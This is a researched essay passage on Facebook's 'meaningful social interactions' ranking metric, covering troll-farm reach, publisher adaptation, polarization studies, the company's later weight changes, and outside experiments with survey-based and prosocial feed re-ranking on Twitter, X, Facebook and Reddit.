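Other pages reposted material that had already drawn heavy engagement elsewhere instead of writing their own. Jeff Allen, then a senior data scientist at Facebook, studied networks of such pages in October 2019. Groups based largely in Kosovo and Macedonia ran the pages for American audiences, and together they reached 140 million US users a month. *MIT Technology Review* later obtained Allen's report.

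Sydney Business Insights' *Facebook a trolls paradise* reports that groups often called troll farms ran all of the top 15 pages aimed at Christian Americans, 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans, and 4 of the top 12 aimed at Native Americans. The Christian pages reached about 75 million users a month, 20 times as many as the next largest Christian page, according to Evangelical Focus' *Eastern European trolls controlled large US Christian Facebook pages*.

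Three-quarters of the people reached had never followed any of the pages. Allen concluded that users had not chosen this material and that "it is our platform that is choosing" to give its publishers enormous reach. The pages therefore depended on whatever made Facebook spread a post further, such as friends' comments and reshares.

Allen's figures come from Facebook's own records, so they are stronger evidence of scale than anything publishers or parties reported. They reveal less about MSI's effect, because Allen counted the audience in 2019 without comparing it with what the same pages would have reached under the old ranking. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) also quotes him as writing that Facebook had not "fundamentally changed" how its platform worked in order to resist such groups. This suggests a weakness that existed before the 2018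 metric, though MSI may have made it worse.

### What pages actually posted

Measuring how publishers adapted requires counting what they published before and after the change. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) came closest to doing this. More than 1,100 American users gave the researchers lists of the public pages and groups they followed. The researchers collected 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023 from a sample of about 17,000 of these pages and groups, and used a language model to decide which posts were political.

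They then fitted a statistical model to the years before each ranking change and used it to predict what would have happened without the change. After January 2018, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than predicted in the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so a predicted share of 18% would correspond to an actual share of about 21% in the first year.

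The number of political posts stayed within 1% of the prediction throughout, so their share rose because pages published fewer posts about everything else. If 18 of every 100 posts had been political and that number had stayed the same, non-political posts would have had to fall from 82 to about 69 for the political share to rise by 15.5%.

Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds. But their data count all the posts that pages published, whether or not they appeared in anyone's feed, so a fall in the count suggests that pages responded to lower reach by posting less. That would fit Peretti's complaint about articles on animals and self-care, which publishers had less reason to produce if fewer people saw them.

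The result counts against the simplest explanation of how publishers adapted, which is that they posted much more about politics. It doesn't rule out that political posts became more hostile, because the researchers counted the posts without measuring their hostility. A party could publish as many posts as before but make most of them attacks, as the Polish party said it had done.

The researchers describe their findings as directional evidence, not precise estimates of one update's effect. Facebook made other changes in the same years, and elections affect how much pages post about politics. The first-year estimate is easier to link to MSI than the four-year estimate, which includes the pandemic and the 2020 election.

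### Did the change make people more divided?

"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz. He added that research showed some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before social media existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization in general, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be more negative. Lars Backstrom, the company's vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that point when he said that any optimization "gets exploited."

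The largest experiments on Facebook's ranking took place around the 2020 US election. Meta worked with outside academics, who published four papers in July 2023. David Garcia reviewed the papers for *Nature* in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (2023) and concluded that they showed the limits of trying to reduce polarization by changing feeds.

One experiment gave consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. The Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics at George Washington University summarizes the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). These users spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook.

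Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's 2020 ranking showed people more incivility but less material from untrustworthy sources. Facebook had changed several of its weights by then, so this comparison doesn't measure the effects of the 2018 version of MSI.

Other participants saw no reshared posts, or saw fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics. None of the three changes detectably altered political attitudes. But reshares did amplify political news, which supports the claim that resharing helped politics spread. Andy Guess of Princeton University, one of the researchers, discussed the findings in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

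Like holdouts, these experiments largely don't measure how publishers respond to a ranking system. Publishers had no reason to change their posts for a small sample of volunteers they couldn't identify. Everyone in the study, whatever feed they had, saw posts by publishers and parties that had been subject to Facebook's incentives for almost three years.

In the example of the publisher with 100 posts, 40 posts are divisive after the publisher adapts, and the ranking gives them 63% of views. If a participant's new feed treats every post equally, 40% of the posts they see are divisive, a fall of 23 percentage points that an experiment could detect. Before Facebook changed the ranking, the same person would have seen 20%. The experiment would miss the remaining 20 points because they come from the publisher's response, which reaches every group equally.

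The outcome also differed from the one Facebook's researchers had worried about in 2019. A voter's opinions can stay the same while the parties she follows become nastier. Three months is also a short time to change political attitudes during a presidential campaign, when most people already have firm views and hear about politics from many other places.

To look for longer-term effects on groups of users, Germano and colleagues treated the 2018 change as a natural experiment. Using Italian polls of about 26,600 people taken between June 2017 and June 2018, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after the change. The probability of holding a position outside the center, center-left or center-right rose by 4.6 percentage points more in the first group (the average for the whole sample was 36%). This difference appeared only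 from the third month.

The same people also became more hostile toward opposing parties relative to their own, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Both results held when the researchers left out the months before the March election. But the poll didn't ask about Facebook, so they relied on internet use instead. The estimate would therefore include the effects of anything else that affected people who followed politics online, including changes on other sites.

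The American comparison is more direct, because the Pew Research Center asked people which platforms they used. Between 2016 and 2019, the share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose more among Facebook users than among users of other social media. The difference ranged from 4 to 7 percentage points across four versions of the analysis, one of which was only marginally significant. Pew had asked the necessary questions in only six surveys, three before the change and three after, so it is hard to check whether the groups had been moving in parallel beforehand.

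Unlike the 2020 experiments, these comparisons can detect the effects of publishers' and parties' behavior, as long as Facebook users were more exposed to it than other people were. If a party used the harsher tone it had learned on Facebook in its television appearances, people who didn't use Facebook would have heard it too, and the comparison would understate the effect. The comparison could also overstate the effect, because it covers whoever was using Facebook at the time of each survey. If moderate people left the platform in 2018, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind.

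## Facebook's repairs to the metric, 2019 to 2022

The complaints from political parties gave Facebook's data scientists an argument for changing the formula. In April 2019, the same month as the internal report on the parties, one data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares," which are reshared posts seen by people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. If Ana posts a rumor and Ben shares it, Ben's friend Carla sees a deep reshare unless she is also friends with Ana or follows her.

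The data scientist gave two reasons, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them, and publishers and political operatives said they relied more on negativity because recent ranking changes favored reshares. Other internal memos reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares."

### Downstream MSI

Facebook's data scientists later focused on a term in the ranking formula called downstream MSI. It raised a post in one person's feed if the model predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Facebook has not published the formula, but a simple version would be

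downstream MSI = P(viewer reshares) × points expected from later comments and shares

Suppose a viewer has a 1% chance of resharing a post, and a reshare would lead to 20 long comments from other people. At the 2018 rate of 30 points each, those comments are worth 600 points, so they add an expected 6 points to the post's score for this viewer. In the earlier example, the cousin's photo scored only 0.5 from the viewer's own likely reactions. Unless Facebook gave the downstream term a low weight, a post could rank high in the feed of someone with little interest in it because of how other people might respond.

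The term was a sensible way to raise total MSI, since publishers' posts contributed to MSI mainly by starting discussions among friends. But several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that heavily shared posts were of lower quality, especially those with long share chains or high predicted downstream engagement.

Early tests at Facebook showed that weakening the term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't report the size of the reduction.

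Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She briefed Mark Zuckerberg and summarized his response for colleagues in an April 2020 memo. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. He was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition was hard to meet. Downstream MSI ranked posts higher if the model predicted they would draw comments and shares, which MSI counted, so removing the term would probably lower MSI even if the feed improved. Facebook was therefore using MSI to judge proposals to fix the effects of MSI. The memo is one person's account of a meeting, and the word "material" allows for small losses in MSI. It is still the clearest evidence that Facebook's chief executive put the goal metric ahead of a repair that had worked on a narrower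 set of posts.

Facebook was willing to go further in countries where it feared violence. It had already made similar changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. An undated internal note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a one-month test in most of the countries it considered at greatest risk, excluding the United States. Three test groups made up 3% of users, with another 1% as a control. The test compared three changes:

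- slowing posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares
- demoting posts at the second reshare or beyond
- removing downstream MSI for shares from all posts, whatever their subject

The team preferred these changes because they didn't require judging individual posts. The existing repair applied only to posts that software had classified as political or health-related, and the software missed many such posts in at-risk countries. A colleague pointed out that the data linking long reshare chains to harmful posts came only from the US. Another employee replied that demoting long chains had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The test was designed for crises, but the team planned to measure its effect on growth, through MSI and sessions, as well as on misinformation and inflammatory posts.

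### The angry reaction

MSI originally gave every emoji reaction 5 points, whether it expressed love or anger. Zuckerberg had encouraged one user to click "angry" to show dislike of a post, although the formula would then show more posts like it. Merrill and Oremus report how the weights changed while a like stayed at 1 point.

| | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018, after the first cut | 4 | 4 |
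| 2020, after the second cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From the fall of 2020 | 0 | 2 |

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. In April 2019 the company introduced a way to demote posts with an unusually high share of angry reactions, though the leaked documents don't make clear where it used this or what effect it had.

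In July employees began circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. They thought this would be easier than building software to detect toxic comments and would raise fewer policy concerns. At the last minute, Facebook dropped a plan to apply the idea worldwide. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" and that the company had chosen not to treat different emotions differently.

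Facebook had a reasonable case for caution about lowering the weight of the anger reaction. One employee called anger a "core human emotion," and another noted that posts that make people angry could be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A lower weight applies equally to posts that expose corruption and posts that spread hatred. The meaning of a reaction also varies by country. Metz describes a December 2019 note explaining that people in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult.

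Further research in 2020 showed that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions, even from friends. This was strong evidence against the original weight, because Facebook had presented MSI as measuring the feedback people found meaningful to give and receive. In July the team asked the communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 points for an angry reaction was more "externally defendable," then settled on 0.

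After the change, users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these results.

Angry reactions were rare, which helps explain why activity held up. A 2020 document counted 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at 5 points each, they would have added about 3% as many points as likes did. Removing those points would have had little effect on most posts but a larger effect on posts that drew many angry reactions. The result also suggests that waiting more than a year after the 2019 proposal preserved little or no activity.

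Facebook later gave the angry reaction a negative weight. In its current list of the predictions it uses to rank posts from friends, groups and pages, Meta states that a predicted angry reaction lowers a post's position.

### Comments that shouldn't count

A change to the angry reaction did not affect angry comments, which were worth far more. In the earlier example of strangers arguing, before the multiplier, 40 angry reactions were worth 200 points and 30 long comments were worth 900.

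In the fall of 2020 Facebook planned to stop counting some "bad interactions," including deleted comments and single-character comments. Until then, a comment of just a period was worth as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Another note in the collection published by Cameron and colleagues describes a plan to remove engagement bait, bullying and excessive commenting from the MSI metric. Employees also debated whether sticker-only comments should count for less.

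Removing these comments from the metric mattered even before any change to the ranking formula, because a team could no longer report a rise in MSI from a feature that produced thousands of one-character comments.

Software can identify single-character comments perfectly, but a rule that excludes only those still counts "yes," a common response to engagement bait. Bullying is much harder to detect, and a filter for it still counts a long, bitter argument at full value if it contains no abuse. No published figures show how much the filters changed what people saw.

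Some posts also had scores so high that Facebook's penalties barely affected them. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Facebook often demoted a harmful post by halving its score, which would still leave a billion-point post with half a billion. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

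High weights on new features added to the problem. Facebook had given live video a weight of up to 600 to encourage its use, which helped some low-quality videos go viral very quickly. It capped this weight at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

### Asking whether a post was worth the time

Facebook was still inferring value from behavior when it reweighted reactions and filtered comments. It also began to rank some posts by predicting how users would answer survey questions, mainly whether a post was "worth your time." In a 15-day test in 2020, adding these predictions to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%, according to leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

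This is a large effect for one new term, and the survey question didn't mention accuracy. People seem to have rated misinformation as less worthwhile than other political posts, or at least the model predicted that they would. But the test covered only political posts and was too short to show whether people would have kept using Facebook as much after several months.

"Worth your time" is also a low bar. Workshop participants said people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so the question can separate bad posts from acceptable ones but not acceptable posts from excellent ones. The question is therefore better suited to reducing misinformation than to finding the posts people value most.

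In 2020, Facebook asked users a different question: "Is this kind of post good for the world?" A person might enjoy a vicious joke about a politician, find it worth the time and still think it bad for the world. Facebook found that posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1% or 2%, were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world." This doesn't show that Facebook's ranking caused the difference, since such posts might spread widely under other systems too.

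An internal Facebook document described the question as support for models that would demote posts causing "unwanted negative experiences." Former employees have said Facebook chose the wording because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was partly a way to justify demotions the company already wanted to make, though the ratings still came from users.

By 2022 Facebook was also using small signs of dislike, such as a click on the X in the corner of a post. Adding a model that predicted dislike raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and the share of people who said posts led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. The change also cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. The improvement is more convincing because Facebook used the survey to check the ranking change rather than as part of the formula, so the system was not evaluated on the same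 predictions it was optimizing.

That October, Facebook introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, but they produced little data. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) explains that someone might use the buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Engineers therefore first trained a model to predict actions such as likes and shares, then adjusted it using the button clicks. For people who never used the buttons, the model estimated preferences from their other activity. The new signal could therefore affect everyone's feed, but for most people it still depended heavily on engagement.

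### Political posts without comments and shares

Facebook's most drastic change to its formula applied only to political content. On an earnings call in January 2021, Zuckerberg said people didn't want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. In February, Facebook began testing ways to show less political content in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the US. In August, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that some tests would put "less emphasis" on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback.

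The wording understated the change. According to a later internal document, quoted by Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* from a 2023 Wall Street Journal story, Facebook would "take away all weight" by which predicted comments and shares raised such a post. This went further than the proposal Zuckerberg had declined to adopt broadly 16 months earlier, which concerned the effects of a post further along a chain of reshares. The new policy also stopped counting the viewer's own predicted comment or share.

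The earlier example of a cousin's photo and a stranger's political post shows what the successive repairs could do. The viewer had a 5% chance of reacting angrily to the political post and a 5% chance of writing a long comment on it. All other weights in the table stay at their 2018 values.

| | Cousin's photo | Stranger's political post |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 points | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| Angry reactions worth 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
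| Angry reactions worth 0, and no credit for predicted comments on political posts | 0.50 | 0 |

Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero is just enough to put the photo first. Removing comments from the formula as well reduces the political post's score to zero. On the real Facebook, the post could still gain points from predicted likes, survey answers and other terms.

In Facebook's surveys during the tests, people with the new ranking said they saw less content they did not find valuable. The company applied the change worldwide in July 2022. It estimated that politics fell from 6% of feed views around the 2020 election to less than 3%, according to the Journal's story as quoted by Social Media Today.

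That fall may not be entirely due to the change in weights. In late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board told the company to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of established news publishers then fell more than views of sources that users trusted less, because established publishers cover many of the demoted topics. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. The company eventually backed off this approach, according to the opening of the Journal's story posted on the Election Law Blog.

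An internal presentation had warned that most users wanted the same amount of political content or more. They complained mainly about divisiveness and misinformation. This is compatible with the favorable survey results, because people can be glad to lose the worst political posts and still want the rest. These complaints suggest that removing the reward for comments and shares was a better response than demoting politics as a subject.

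Neither approach improved Facebook's reputation. The share of US users who thought it had a negative effect on politics stayed at about 60%. Usage fell after the company removed comments and shares from the ranking of political content, but Facebook kept the change. In this area at least, it accepted the kind of tradeoff that Zuckerberg had resisted in 2020. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking in the News Feed, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

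Publishers also suffered. Facebook had warned them that their traffic might fall, and an outside study, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), concluded that algorithm changes had made news less visible.

Facebook has since loosened the policy. In 2025 it announced that it would treat political content more like other posts, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*. The company has not explained whether predicted comments and shares again raise political posts in the feed ranking. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that this question matters more than the end of Facebook's fact-checking program, which received far more attention. It also asks whether Facebook will undo the limits on long reshare chains introduced to protect people in Ethiopia.

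### A month and two years without quality terms

Most of these repairs reduced activity by an uncertain amount, which Facebook usually estimated with short tests. In the long experiment with fewer quality terms, users were more active after a month but less active after two years, which showed how misleading short tests could be. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms," sites that exist mainly to show ads.

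After a month, the people with fewer quality terms saw about 0.4% more posts. A team judging the quality terms by this result would have concluded that they reduced activity on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the two-year result, which they take from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

This is probably because clickbait attracts clicks immediately but repeatedly disappoints people, who gradually use Facebook less. The experiment may understate the long-term benefit of the quality terms because, like other holdouts, it couldn't measure how publishers would respond if Facebook dropped the penalties for everyone.

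This result weakens the case for rejecting a repair because it lowers MSI in a short test. It doesn't prove that removing downstream MSI from all posts would have increased activity in the long run, because the experiment tested different terms. Facebook would have needed a similarly long test to find out.

### The case for continual adjustment

Facebook has defended this series of repairs as the normal way to run a ranking metric. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company continually updated MSI in response to research and feedback from users. In 2021, a memo to staff titled *Our Position on Polarization and Elections* said Facebook had refined MSI over time "as we do with all ranking metrics." Backstrom conceded that any optimization gets exploited but pointed out that Facebook employed a team to catch the abuse.

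No team could have found the correct value of a comment in a month, and publishers would have adapted to whatever value it chose. Facebook's own researchers discovered most of the faults described here, and several repairs worked. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how favoring engagement might backfire.

But continual adjustment is a good defense only if the company acts on what it learns. Facebook's data scientists linked angry reactions to misinformation in 2019, but the company didn't remove their weight until fall 2020. It also learned in 2019 that publishers and political parties were exploiting reshares, but it didn't remove predicted shares from political ranking until 2021, or worldwide until 2022. Proposed changes also had to pass a test based on the metric they were meant to correct.

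A US senator asked Facebook how it resolved conflicts between its main goals and its measures of integrity, and who decided. Facebook (2021) replied that it aimed to build the best app over the long term and that safety was an important part of its assessment, but it did not name a decision-maker. Stepanov's memo from the previous year, however, records Zuckerberg setting the condition himself.

### Recommended video displaces MSI

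In early 2019, before Facebook made most of these repairs, its ranking team gave up on MSI as a way to increase sessions. The only explanation Metz gives is a line from an internal note, "the dynamics of Feed are changing constantly."

The most plausible reason is a limited supply of posts from friends. Ranking can't make friends write more posts, and original posts had been declining for years. Once Facebook had placed the most discussed posts near the top of the feed, giving comments still more weight would have brought fewer people back. Public videos were far more plentiful, and Facebook had already turned to them after losing daily users in India.

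Zuckerberg could have had reason to insist on MSI in April 2020 even if it was no longer a good way to gain sessions. Sessions count visits, while MSI counts people's interactions with one another once they arrive. A feed full of recommended videos can raise visits while people comment less, which would give executives who still cared about comments a reason to guard MSI more closely.

Parts of MSI survive in Facebook's ranking system, according to the company's published explanations. In June 2023 Facebook released a list of the predictions it uses to rank posts from friends, groups and pages, and announced the list in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). The system has more than 100 prediction models. The group Facebook uses most often includes the probability that a person will share a post or "meaningfully interact" with it through some mix of comments, reactions,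 shares and viewing time. It also includes the number of further comments a post will get if the person comments on it or shares it. The second prediction closely resembles downstream MSI, which Facebook had removed only for political and health posts. The prediction that a person will find a post "worth your time" is in the next group, which Facebook uses less often.

More recent descriptions put less emphasis on interactions. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers the same kinds of posts and lists ten significant predictions. Four are about whether a person will skip something, and two are about how strongly they want to engage with friends and other connections. For posts from accounts people don't follow, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions of viewing time, likes and shares, but not of comments.

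Facebook's ranking of short video differs most from its 2018 approach. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists ten predictions used to choose what to show next. Seven concern opening a video, watching it or continuing to the next one. The others are the probability that someone will like the video, hide it or ask to see less like it. None concerns comments or shares, and the explanation doesn't mention a survey. Comments may still count, because Meta says its lists for these systems cover only some of the significant predictions, and it publishes no weights. Still, predicted watch time is the quickest guide to which videos Facebook now recommends from outside a person's circle of friends, which is close to YouTube's approach in 2012.

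## Outside tests of ranking by what users say they want, 2020 to 2026

Facebook set the weight of a comment in about a month, then corrected it over several years. In their study of Twitter, which treats value as something researchers can only infer, Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to learn such weights from data. Belli worked at Twitter, Milli was an intern there and Hardt was a paid consultant to the company. Later researchers worked without Twitter's help. They first asked users about individual posts, then changed what people saw in their feeds.

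### Inferring value from a rare signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt studied notifications that recommended tweets. People could open a notification and then reply, retweet or click on a link. They could also tap "See less often," which few did. The researchers treated each notification as either valued or not, although nobody could observe which, and assumed that people never valued one they had asked to see less often. They called this explicit signal an anchor and used it to estimate how strongly every other action indicated value.

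Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Twitter's algorithm chooses 200,000 notifications and people open 30,000 of them. The researchers assumed that people value half of the notifications the algorithm chooses and none of those Twitter sends at random. If people open 10% of the random notifications, they should also open about 10% of the 100,000 unwanted ones the algorithm chose, or 10,000. They must have valued the other 20,000 they opened.

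Now suppose 500 people tap "See less often," all after opening the notification. Those taps must come from the 10,000 notifications that people opened but did not want, so the tap rate among them is 5%, and each tap represents 20 unwanted notifications. Multiplying the number of taps among people who took a particular action by 20 then gives an estimate of the unwanted notifications that led to that action.

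| Action after opening | Number of people | "See less often" taps | Estimated unwanted | Estimated share valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 2,000 | 7 | 140 | 93% |
| Click on a link | 2,000 | 16 | 320 | 84% |

As a formula,

P(valued | action) = 1 − (tap rate among people who took the action) / (tap rate among opened, unwanted notifications)

An action is strong evidence of value if the people who take it rarely ask to see less. The percentages in the table match the real estimates for Twitter, which came from three days of data. The estimates were 65% for clicking on a notification, 77% for watching a video and 95% for staying on a tweet for more than 12 seconds.

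The model can also learn from combinations of actions, whereas a formula with one fixed weight for time in the app treats every long stay the same. When people opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the estimated chance that they valued the notification was 91%. When they clicked on it inside the app, a long stay was weaker evidence because they were already using Twitter, and the estimate was 64%.

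The results depend heavily on how the researchers connect the actions. In the example, if they ignored that people open notifications before tapping "See less often", they would spread the 500 taps over all 100,000 unwanted notifications, so each tap would represent 200 of them. The estimated share of valued notifications would fall to 30% among people who replied, and the 2,000 link clicks would imply 3,200 unwanted notifications, which is impossible because there were fewer clicks than that. The researchers had this problem in an earlier version, where they estimated the value of a link click at 32%, below the 50% they had assumed before seeing any action.

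The researchers corrected the model after noticing that people often open a notification to decide whether they want it. The correction makes sense, but they judged the new version partly by whether its estimates looked reasonable, so those estimates are weak evidence that the model measures value. They suggested comparing the model with survey answers but did not report doing so, or what happened when Twitter ranked by it.

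The calculation also assumes that people who reply to an unwanted tweet are as likely to tap "See less often" as others who opened one, but some may argue with the tweet's author instead. If only 1% of unhappy repliers tapped the button, the 7 taps would represent 700 unwanted notifications, and the share valued would fall from 93% to 65%.

### Asking Twitter users about each tweet

With surveys, researchers don't need to infer value from replies. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random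 order.

The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their own political side | +0.08 |
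| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

For the last two rows, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown, and the researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations would be about 0.14 points, equivalent to 14 of every 100 answers changing from "yes" to "indifferent."

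Engagement ranking therefore did slightly better than chronological order overall but worse on politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when their feed was ranked by engagement. A company that judged the ranking by time spent would have missed people's dissatisfaction with the political tweets in that feed.

The researchers predicted in a preregistered hypothesis that the engagement-ranked tweets would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that a platform would want users to leave in a good mood. The hypothesis failed, as readers reported more happiness but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Among political tweets alone, the increase in anger was much larger than the other changes, at 0.75 standard deviations for anger expressed and 0.37 for anger felt.

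The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, so the averages may not apply to all users. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because users tend to follow accounts it has shown them, and people who post may already have learned to write the kinds of posts it ranks highly. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison may understate the long-term effect of engagement ranking.

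### A feed rebuilt from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed for each person from the 10 tweets that person most wanted to see. They had only about 20 different tweets per person to choose from and broke ties at random. Someone who answered "yes" to 6 tweets, "indifferent" to 8 and "no" to 6 would get the 6 "yes" tweets plus 4 chosen at random from the 8 "indifferent" ones.

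The rebuilt feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

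Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make a feed more pleasant partly by removing disagreement. The researchers avoided this by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward an out-group. Hostile content fell sharply, and the reader's own side did not gain. In the example, this rule would affect only the 4 places filled from "indifferent" tweets. The rule improved the result by adding the researchers' judgment about hostility to the users' answers.

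A platform can choose from far more than 20 tweets, including civil posts from the other side that people might welcome. But it would have to predict most of the survey answers, as platforms' own survey models do, whereas the researchers had a real answer for every tweet.

The experiment also can't show how authors would respond to a change in reach, because they had written all the tweets before anyone reordered them. Suppose a party's supporters answer "yes" to its attacks on opponents, while opponents answer "no" to everything it posts. In the rebuilt feeds, supporters see the attacks, and opponents no longer see even the party's polite posts. On a real platform, the party would notice this in its figures and might write more attacks. Other authors might become more civil if they found that general outrage no longer reached people. The answers collected in 2023 can't show which response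 would be more common.

A smaller study suggests that people can describe a feed they would prefer to one ranked by engagement. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to arrange a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants found their feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed to maximize engagement. They balanced accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance instead of choosing only serious news. The researchers had selected people whose behavior differed from their stated preferences, and the participants were judging their own work. The study doesn't show whether anyone would keep using such a feed.

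### Re-ranking live feeds

By 2025, researchers could use browser extensions to rearrange posts as people scrolled, without a platform's permission, and measure how people responded over days or months. In the two experiments below, the researchers ranked posts by qualities they thought would make a feed better for society, such as less partisan hostility, rather than by each person's own ratings.

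*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports an experiment that changed the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 degrees colder. Seeing more of them also made people sadder and angrier right away. Rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly.

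*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger experiment, run on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, and analyzed 9,386 of them. They chose two of the alternatives themselves and selected the other three through a competition.

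| Alternative | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones predicted to interest both parties |
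| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics |

On average, the five alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The result was only just significant, and the researchers tested ten primary outcomes. If the alternatives had no effect on any outcome and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one appearing significant at the 5% level would be about 40%. But the effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the size of the effect was similar to that in the ten-day experiment, which makes a chance result less likely.

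People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether, in the past two weeks, participants had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Well-being did not change detectably. A ranking change can therefore reduce hostility while making users' experience worse.

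The decline came mainly from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts that people may have valued. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no real cycle of user testing and that news about the other party may be "kind of a downer." Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which only reordered posts and comments, had the best combination of results. It reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant decline in experience, although the experiment was too small to show that it was better than the others.

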